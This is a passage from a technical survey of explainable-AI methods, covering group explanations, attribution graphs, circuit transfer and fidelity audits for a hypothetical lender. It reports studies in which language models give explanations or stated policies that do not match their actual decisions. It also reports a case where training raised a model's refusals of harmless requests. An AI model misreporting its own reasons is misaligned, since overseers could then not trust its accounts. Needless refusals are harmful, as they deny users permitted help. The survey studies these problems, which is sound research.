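For β up to 6, the solution is a = 3 − β/2 and b = −3 + β/2. The slopes are 2 and −2 when β is 2, and both reach 0 when β is 6. The two explanations then agree, but they wrongly show growth as having no effect for either applicant. Because the applicants' true slopes average 0, someone who checked only the average effect would find no error.

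MAME partly corrects for this by fitting a new explanation, without the penalty, to each finished group. This restores the slope of 3 for a group of businesses, but not for a group that mixes both types, because no single slope fits all its members.

The groups therefore depend heavily on which cases the analyst links. In tests on public datasets, MAME's developers sorted the cases by the model's output and linked only immediate neighbours, so every group covered an unbroken range of outputs. For the lender, such groups could never separate businesses from private applicants, because both have the same distribution of scores. A would sit next to a private home owner whose borrowing shrank by one unit, because both score 4, even though their slopes are opposite. The developers warn that users must choose the links carefully.

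MAME was tested against two other methods. SP-LIME selects representative cases and reuses their LIME explanations, while Two Step computes all the LIME explanations first and then combines them without querying the model again. The tests measured infidelity, the squared difference between an explanation's prediction of how the output will change when a case moves away from a baseline and the actual change. Across five datasets and two kinds of model, MAME had the lowest or joint lowest infidelity in seven of ten comparisons and came second in the others. For neural networks, it reduced infidelity by 34% compared with SP-LIME and 8% compared with Two Step. For random forests, the reductions were 11% and 2%, though SP-LIME did slightly better on the home-equity data (0.05 against 0.06).

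These figures average over all levels of the tree, so they could look good even if the global explanation were bad. Suppose a tree for the lender had 100 levels and only the top one mixed businesses with private applicants. For a one-unit change in borrowing growth, the squared error would be 9 at the top and 0 everywhere else. The average would be only 0.09, even though the global explanation was wrong by 3 points for every applicant. Anyone using such a tree should measure fidelity separately at each level that readers will see.

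A study with people tested the group level directly. Thirty data scientists from three technology companies, none of them finance experts, played the role of loan officers. Each saw four group explanations of a random forest trained on the home-equity data, all from one of the three methods. They then assigned ten applications to the groups and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment:

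| | MAME | SP-LIME | Two Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the guesses | 0.033 | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| Applications matched to the right group, out of 10 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The typical error was about 18 percentage points with MAME and 33 with the other two methods. That is a large difference, even with only ten people per method, but the other two methods were weak baselines. If the model's predictions ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, answering 50% every time would have given a mean squared error of about 0.083, or a typical error of about 29 percentage points, which is better than either of those methods. Picking one of four groups at random would have been right 2.5 times out of 10, so people who used Two Step did much worse than chance. Its explanations may have led them to the wrong groups. A comparison with people who saw no explanation would have made it clearer how much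 MAME helped.

The oil-pump case tested whether experts could make sense of the groups. The model was a neural network that predicted one type of failure from sensor readings at 2,500 wells. After the experts recognised different manufacturers in two of MAME's groups, they told both MAME and Two Step which wells belonged to four groups of similar manufacturers. MAME's four groups then matched the manufacturer groups completely, while Two Step's mixed them. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts had supplied the grouping. MAME also found a group of pumps that no longer produced oil, which the operators were running at high speed until they failed.

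Letting every case share part of one explanation also ties the levels together. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) train a single surrogate for the whole model and adapt it to each case with a linear transformation learned by a second model. They report accurate and stable explanations with less computation than fitting a new surrogate for every case. Sharing a surrogate doesn't guarantee that the transformation for a given case is right, so local fidelity still has to be tested separately.

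### Merging local rules

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) builds a global explanation from rules for single cases. It repeatedly merges the two sets of rules that apply to the most similar cases. If two rules give the same outcome, it joins them into a broader rule. If they conflict, it keeps the more faithful rule and narrows the other. It accepts a merge only if the result improves a score that rewards fidelity and short rules.

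Joining can introduce exceptions. Suppose the lender starts with two rules that are always true:

- Refuse private applicants whose growth is above 1/3.
- Refuse private applicants who own no home and whose growth is above −1/3.

The join keeps the wider range of growth and drops home ownership, because only one rule mentions it. The new rule is to refuse all private applicants whose growth is above −1/3, but it holds for only 79% of them. The exceptions are private home owners with growth between −1/3 and 1/3, who all get a loan. GLocalX might reject this merge, but its test balances fidelity against simplicity and doesn't forbid exceptions.

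The benefit is a very short explanation. The table shows how often each kind of explanation gave the same output as the opaque model, with the number of rules in brackets:

| Data and model | GLocalX | Full decision tree | All local rules, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 91.7% (1,068) | 88.0% (6,838) |
| Reoffending, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 90.6% (452) | 65.8% (1,515) |
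| German credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 83.0% (76) | 76.6% (210) |

Merging clearly helped on the reoffending data, but the gain on the other two datasets is harder to judge. On both of them, a version of GLocalX without access to the real data had exactly the same fidelity as the unmerged rules. This could happen if both sets of rules gave nearly everyone the most common output. If so, GLocalX was only 2 or 3 percentage points better than giving nearly everyone the same output.

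The global rules can also conflict. In Setzu and colleagues' published set for the reoffending model, one rule predicts no reoffending for men under 45 with at least four earlier offences. Another predicts reoffending for anyone whose past time in prison is below 8. When a man fits both, GLocalX follows the more accurate rule, so readers need to know the order of the rules as well as their content. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that the merged rules can be less accurate for a single case than the original local rule.

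Two methods try to lose less information when they build global explanations from local ones. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a few local formulas that together predict the model's outputs well and uses them as the global explanation, without merging them. This works because many local explanations are nearly the same. *CFIRE* (2025) finds sets of features that often appear together in local explanations and builds rules only from those features. Its tests showed that the choice of local method strongly affects the quality of the rules. Global rules built this way may match the local explanations well, but they can't be better than the local method that supplied the features.

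### Counterfactuals at all three levels

Because opposite changes cancel out when an analyst averages counterfactuals, Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, search for shared directions of change instead. Each person's counterfactual is

x′ = x + k·d

where x is the person's current description, d is a direction of change and k is how far this person has to go. With one direction for everybody, the result is a global explanation. With a separate direction for each person, it is local. For groups, the method starts with many directions and adds a penalty that reduces their number, so it finds the groups and their advice in the same search. Other terms in the formula require the change to reverse the decision, keep it small and make the new description resemble real cases.

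For the lender, the method could give refused businesses a direction in which growth rises and refused private applicants one in which growth falls. Each member's advice would then always have the same direction as the group's.

On the home-equity data, all three versions reversed every decision:

| Level | Directions | Distance from the original case | Plausibility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
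| Global | 1 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Group | 17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Local | one per person | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The group version had more freedom than the global one, but its changes were larger and less plausible. The search may have stopped before it found the best solution, or the penalties for forming groups may have moved it away from that solution. A simpler local method made changes with a distance of only 0.16, though Furman and colleagues argue that very small changes often produce unrealistic cases.

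A separate example with the same data allowed changes only to five features that people can influence fairly quickly, and limited those changes. For instance, the share of available card credit in use could only fall. The method found six groups. Some mainly needed more accounts in good standing, while others needed to reduce their card debt.

The method requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, which rules out random forests and boosted trees unless the analyst first trains a smooth model to imitate them. The three levels also come from separate searches with different settings, so the direction from a local search may differ from the one for that person's group. If the lender publishes advice for groups, it should base each member's letter on the group's direction instead of running a new local search.

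## The three levels in neural networks and language models

The lender's inputs mean the same thing for every applicant. X1 is always borrowing growth, so it makes sense to average its effect over all applicants or compare it between businesses and private borrowers. An image model's inputs are pixels, and the same pixel may show a horse's ear in one photograph and the sky in another, so its average importance across photographs means very little. Words vary less in meaning than pixels do. LIME could expose the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" because that word had much the same effect in every message, but the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it.

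Researchers therefore look inside the network for units that do keep their meaning. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results, known as activations, to the next layer. An internal feature is a pattern of activations that appears when the input has some property, such as mentioning Michael Jordan. People often call the property a concept if they can recognise it. A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together produce one behaviour, such as adding two numbers.

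Nobody labels these units in advance, so an analyst must find them before measuring their importance. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Many methods therefore train a second model to find the internal features instead of treating single neurons as the units. Like any surrogate, the second model can misrepresent the original.

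### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

The usual explanation for a decision about one image is a heatmap showing how much each pixel contributed to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a common way to compute it, starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. A heatmap can reveal that a model got the right answer for a bad reason. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. But as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, looking at heatmaps one by one can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts like this.

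Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), fills in the group level:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all images of one class.
2. Add up the values within small blocks of pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarser and easier to compare.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to each other and link the similar ones.
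4. Look for clusters of heatmaps with many links inside the cluster and few to the rest.
5. Inspect the images in each cluster to work out which strategy the model used.

The 2026 reproducibility study shows this with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and the rest white, and SpRAy found two clusters. In one, the model recognised the zero by its colour, and in the other by its shape. Both clusters contain zeros, so checking the labels alone wouldn't have separated them.

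Heatmaps can be used to group cases by the model's reasons, as R-LOCO's lists are for tabular data. The 2019 paper also applied SpRAy to recordings of the Atari game Video Pinball, where clusters of heatmaps isolated phases of play that were harder to find in the game frames. A follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), turned an intermediate result of the clustering into a two-dimensional map so analysts could search larger collections by eye.

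A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what the model recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adds this information by following the relevance through chosen internal units. It gives an analyst a separate heatmap for each concept in one image. Because the same units operate in every image, the analyst can also collect them into an atlas of the concepts the model has learned. SpRAy can now start from these concept heatmaps as well as ordinary ones. Someone still has to name the clusters and concepts, and may name them wrongly.

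### Attribution graphs for one prompt

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The three levels then look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One prompt | A graph of the internal features behind the next token |
| Group | A family of prompts, such as all two-digit additions | A circuit |
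| Global | Any text the model might read | An account of what the weights do |

The AI company Anthropic published a method for the local level in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an attribution graph, in which each node is an active internal feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. It works as follows:

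1. **Train a substitute for part of the model.** Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. A second network learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from up to 30 million internal features. A penalty keeps most of them inactive, so that only about 235 are active per token in the largest version for Haiku.
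2. **Adapt the substitute to the prompt.** The researchers freeze the attention pattern that the original model had on this prompt and add a correction wherever the substitute's output is off.
3. **Compute the arrows.** The contribution of one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them. With attention frozen, the contributions to each feature add up to its total input.
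4. **Prune the graph.** The default settings typically remove nine nodes in ten while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. **Label the features.** People look at texts in which each feature is active, describe what the texts have in common and merge features with similar roles.
6. **Test the graph.** The researchers suppress some features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

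For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph had several parallel paths. One computed the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Another estimated that the sum was around 92. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the paths were separate, but it didn't predict every output exactly.

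The corrections in step 2 make the adapted substitute match the model's output exactly on the prompt, so this match is not evidence of fidelity. Without the corrections, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of a set of moderately difficult cases. The tests in step 6 are more informative. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over several layers.

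Freezing attention can also leave out the main part of an explanation. Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended with "B", the label for 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B next to the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

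### Why the weights are hard to read

Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the model's general mechanisms directly from the substitute's weights, which are the same for every prompt, but found most of the connections difficult to understand. Millions of features write to and read from the same stream of numbers, so almost every pair has some connection, even if the two features are never active on the same text. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game led to features with no clear relation to games.

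Their partial remedy multiplies each weight V by a factor that depends on how often the source feature s and the target feature t are active together:

adjusted weight = V · average(aₛ·aₜ) / average(aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the two activations, averaged over a large collection of text. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. Many more of the game feature's connections made sense after this change.

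But the adjustment also removes connections through which one feature suppresses another. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for well-known names switch them off. If the suppression always works, the two kinds of feature are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0 even though this connection is the reason the model answers. The adjusted weights also depend on the collection of text, much as Shapley values depend on the reference population, and they leave out information that attention moves between tokens.

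Restricting the analysis to one family of prompts worked better. The researchers ran all 10,000 additions from 0+0 to 99+99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36+59.

But addition is an unusually tidy family of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger substitutes made this worse because their features were more specific. Two correct graphs for very similar prompts can therefore have few features in common, so a person has to decide which features count as the same before comparing the graphs.

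### Starting from the whole network

Parameter decomposition works in the opposite direction, first splitting the whole network's weights into parts and then finding which parts each input needs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require that the parts add up to the original weights, that any one input need as few of them as possible, and that each part be simple. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks but needed too much computation for larger ones.

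Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a more practical version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the original method kept a set number of parts with the highest attributions, while the new one trains a function to predict which parts matter for each input. The new method also limits each part to detecting one pattern in a layer's input and adding one pattern to its output.

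In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed it into about 10,000 working parts, leaving out only the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. On average, the model needed 205 of these parts, or about 2%, at each token.

To decide which parts an input needs, the method requires the output to stay nearly the same whichever of the other parts the analyst removes, keeps or weakens. Removing all the others at once would be too weak a test, as the lender's formula, F = 3·X1·X2 + X3, shows. Suppose someone splits it into 3·X1 + X3, needed only for businesses, and −3·X1 + X3, needed only for private applicants. Each part alone gives the exact score for every applicant of its type. But adding the two gives 2·X3, which is 2 for both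 A and B, instead of 4 and −2. The local explanations are exact, but nobody could combine them into an explanation of the whole model. The stricter test rejects this split because adding the part an applicant supposedly doesn't need changes the score.

If a decomposition passes the test, explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose input x₁ needs the set of parts S₁ and input x₂ needs S₂. The two sets together should then still give the right output for both inputs:

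f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

An analyst could continue in this way from single prompts to families of prompts and, in principle, to the whole network.

The 2026 decomposition only partly passes. With only the parts the method marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It reached 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of these parts completely change the output.

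Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this robustness is necessary for local explanations to be combined correctly. They argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because unused parts of a network still produce a little noise, which someone who searches hard enough can exploit. That seems reasonable for rare combinations that no analyst would ever try, but anyone combining explanations of many prompts should test the combination they end up with. The list of parts also doesn't explain how the parts interact inside the network's non-linear steps, a question Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

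### Whether a circuit explains other prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit by running a model on several hundred prompts for one task and keeping the connections that matter most on average. They then often describe it as the model's mechanism for that task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such a circuit also explains other versions of the task. They measured a circuit's fidelity as

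(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to a particular wrong one. The result is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model with the circuit's parts disabled.

They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the grammar, difficulty or subject. In the task of identifying the indirect object, for example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". For each pair of versions, they applied the circuit from one to the other and counted a failure if it did detectably worse than the other version's own circuit. The table combines the results for three models:

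| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of 136 pairs worked both ways, which suggests that a circuit from one kind of prompt is a poor guide to the task as a whole, although 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded when each direction is counted separately. About three-quarters of the pairs come from the task with boxes, so these totals mostly describe that task. Some of its failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in the list had a fidelity of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

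High fidelity on a group of prompts doesn't show that the prompts share one mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from a mix of addition problems and box questions. Its fidelity was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as that of the circuits extracted for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit simply included connections from both.

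Circuits can also have different connections but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those extracted with common words also worked on rare words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated runs on the same kind of words produced different circuits. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, overlap was a weak guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither.

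The two studies are compatible, because changing how common the words are is a much smaller change than rewriting the grammar or asking about a different position. Other recent results also suggest that transfer depends on what changes:

- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. They mostly transferred when only the prompts or only the expected answers changed, but failed when both changed, often even though the full model could still do the task.
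- *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a circuit for matching verbs to their subjects that worked across most sentence patterns. An adverb just before the verb was an exception.
- *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared sums in digits with sums in words. Models that didn't use their digit circuit on the worded version almost always failed, but using it didn't guarantee success.

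An analyst can also use the model's behaviour to define the families of prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. In the small model GPT-2, the circuits formed two clear clusters, depending on which name came first. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by the connections that mattered in each. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, this grouping largely separated the two versions. In five of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits differed in which prompts they explained, compared with two pairs when the groups were random. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to find only the clearest differences.

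### Whether a stated reason predicts similar answers

A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. The explanation is easy to obtain and read, but it may not describe what produced the answer. One test, called counterfactual simulatability, is whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. This is related to sufficiency, because a reason that is also true of a similar case should usually lead to the same answer.

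Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025. They asked each model to classify people from short profiles, for example by whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a real profile that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

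gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, which the stated principle doesn't explain.

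Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model family, such as GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, written by a model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The drop was consistent but small, and the substitute explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the original gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

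*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests of such explanations overlook randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that asking for an explanation can itself affect the answer. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness for two models. For Qwen3-32B, randomness limited the achievable gain to 78%, but the actual gain was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

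*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a script containing a function for choosing random numbers, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

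Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict the results of such edits. They gave a strong language model the conversation and a proposed edit, with or without access to one of three tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. They didn't test attribution graphs and excluded methods that intervene in the model, so the result applies only to reading activations. Still, a list of the features active on one prompt may not help much in predicting what the model will do on the next.

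Training was more successful. Models trained on the results of these experiments became better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour, even on prompts from a new source. Training them to write full explanations gave mixed results.

### Whether a stated policy matches single decisions

People can also ask a model for its policy on a whole class of requests, which gives a group explanation in the model's own words. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) compared such policies with individual decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, stated that it wouldn't respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers when asked.

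To measure the mismatch, a second model read each stated policy and wrote new requests that the policy implied Llama would refuse or accept. Llama refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused according to its own policy. Pres and colleagues then trained it in two ways, rewarding agreement between policy and behaviour each time:

| | Before training | Policy changed to fit behaviour | Behaviour changed to fit policy |
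|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when the policy implied refusal | 36% | 92% | 62% |
| Gain in predicting refusals from the policy | −9% | 81% | −29% |

The second row uses the same measure of gain as Mayne and colleagues, on a separate set of borderline requests. A negative value means that reading the policy made predictions worse. Changing the policy gave a more accurate explanation than changing the behaviour. Changing the behaviour reduced the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 1% to 10%.

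A model can also behave consistently without being able to describe the pattern. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins. For some coins, the training data included flips but not the probability of heads. The model could produce realistic flips for these coins, but its stated probabilities were further from the true ones than if it had given the same average probability for every coin. Rewarding agreement between its stated probabilities and its own flips corrected much of this error, including for coins left out of that training.

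Rewarding agreement can favour vague policies, because they agree with almost anything. Without safeguards, models drifted towards saying their policy was to "be safe", which was arguably true but didn't help anyone predict a decision. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions and having several judges with different ethical views apply each policy. The training requests also had to include some the model would refuse. Another model, Qwen3-8B, accepted nearly everything, so a vague policy could score as well as a precise one.

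## Checking a finished set of explanations

Before the lender publishes its explanations, someone who didn't build them should check them. This assessor can run five checks, starting with tests that can rule out an explanation immediately and ending with retraining the model, which takes the most work. The assessor should write down a pass mark for each check before seeing any results. A developer can make an explanation look acceptable even when the model isn't, so the assessor should query the model directly instead of relying on the developer's figures.

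### Fidelity at every level on fresh data

An explanation can match the cases its developer built it on and still fail on new ones. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore used half of each dataset to train the model, 30% to fit the explanations, 10% to tune them and the last 10% only for the final test.

The assessor needs to compute a separate figure for each level. For a surrogate of the whole model, this is the share of new cases for which the surrogate and the model give the same decision. For a group explanation, the assessor changes a feature for some members and compares the change in their scores with the change the explanation predicts. For a single decision, the assessor makes the change the explanation describes and runs the model again.

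*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of fidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a score gives one point for having a or b, and another point for having both c and d, so someone with all four scores 2. One measure keeps a single feature and removes the rest. Keeping only a lowers the score to 1, while keeping only c lowers it to 0, so a looks like the better explanation. Another measure removes a single feature and keeps the rest. Removing a changes nothing, while removing c lowers the score to 1, so c looks better.

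The assessor should choose the measure that fits the explanation's claim. Keeping only the features named in the explanation tests whether they were enough for the result, and removing them tests whether the result depended on them.

If a surrogate fails, the developer can allow it more questions. If a group explanation fails, the developer should look for a way to split the group further. If an explanation of a single decision fails, the lender shouldn't send it out.

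### Fidelity for different groups of people

A good average can also hide poor explanations for some people. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average:

shortfall = max over groups j of (fidelity for everyone − fidelity for group j)

The table gives this shortfall, in percentage points, for explanations of neural networks:

| Prediction and groups compared | LIME | Additive surrogate | Surrogate tree |
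|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, five racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| High income, women and men | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Death in intensive care, women and men | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending, two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The group with the least faithful explanations isn't always the minority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between women and men, but the sex with the lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the overall average, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the people. Fidelity scores for small groups need caution, since a true fidelity of 90% could easily be measured as 80% in a group of 30 people.

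SHAP had no gap when it kept every feature, because its values add up to the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when the researchers shortened the explanations to fewer features. Since a refusal letter lists only a few reasons, the assessor should test the shortened version.

Equal fidelity across groups isn't enough either. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference between its average signed errors for those groups. For example, the small tree that approves businesses whose borrowing grew and private applicants whose borrowing shrank matches 87% of the invented lender's decisions for home owners and 87% for everyone else. But its mistakes for home owners are all refusals, and its mistakes for the others are all approvals. The tree approves 50% of each group, while the lender approves 63%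 of home owners and 37% of the rest, so an auditor who relied on the tree would miss a gap of 26 points.

Giving more weight to the cases that LIME's formulas got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Balancing the groups in a surrogate tree's training data didn't help on most datasets. If a gap persists, the lender should at least publish fidelity for each group.

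Later work suggests that the problem is common. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six methods and found sizeable, statistically significant gender differences in explanation quality in roughly 49% to 60% of the combinations tested, depending on the method. Popoola and Sheppard describe a study of healthcare predictions in which fidelity and stability were lower for minority patients. The study attributed this to minority patients often being under-represented in the training data, which makes estimates for them less reliable.

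Errors can also appear when a language model turns the numbers into text. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the top three SHAP features of people who had received an unfavourable prediction, and asked for an explanation in plain words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction of effect for 99% of the features, but the much smaller GPT-4o-mini did so for only 71%.

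The smaller models' mistakes affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience. As a result, the text correctly described whether the most important feature counted for or against the person in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's. Hiding sex and age from the language model didn't remove these gaps, because the employees' other details caused them. The two most expensive models had none of these gaps.

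Those two models still showed other differences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the race of law school applicants, it assured 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that their race or gender had played no role. These assurances took up part of a 250-word limit, so non-white applicants learned less about their other features. Hiding race mostly solved this problem. The assessor should therefore compare each finished text with the numbers behind it, separately for each group, and test it with and without the sensitive details.

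### Contributions that add up under one reference population

For every case, the base value plus the contributions should equal the model's output. The averages of the signed contributions should also match the group and global figures. The assessor can run both tests on all cases at once and look at the largest difference.

Two exact calculations of the same quantity should differ only by rounding. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), two calculations of the same quantity for every declined applicant differed by at most 0.00000072, which is consistent with rounding. A difference of 0.01 in an exact calculation would point to a mistake or a change of reference population. If the values are estimated by sampling, the difference should shrink as the sample grows.

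This check applies only within one method. *General Considerations*, part of the documentation for the commercial tool Driverless AI, warns users not to expect LIME's explanations to relate directly to scores that measure the effect of leaving a feature out.

The assessor should also ask whether the reference population suits the reader. For refused applicants, Shanklin and colleagues recommend a reference close to the approval threshold, because the letter has to explain why the applicant fell short of it. If the lender compares B, the private home owner whose borrowing grew by one unit, with a private home owner whose borrowing grew by a third of a unit, the whole difference of −2 points comes from borrowing growth.

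The lender should say which approved applicants it used for comparison, since "compared with approved applicants" could suggest people with spotless records. Applicants near the threshold don't necessarily have good records. In the data behind *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the approved applicants used for comparison averaged 0.62 seriously overdue accounts, while the whole population averaged 0.38.

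Even contributions that add up exactly can rank the most useful reason too low. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a letter listing the two largest contributions would name missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

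Ranking reasons by the effect of changing one feature at a time has the opposite weakness. If a case has two faults and either is enough for a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. An assessor should run both rankings and look closely at any feature that appears near the top of only one.

### Counterexamples to every stated reason

For each reason the lender gives, the assessor should look for people who fit it but got a different decision. When the reason is for a refusal, the search has to include approved applicants, who were not sent a letter.

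Checking random cases can miss the exceptions to a rule. The exceptions to the earlier rule "private, with growth of at least 0.25" make up about 4% of the people who fit it, so a random check of 50 such people has a 13% chance of finding none. A more reliable check starts with people who only just meet the rule and changes their other features one at a time.

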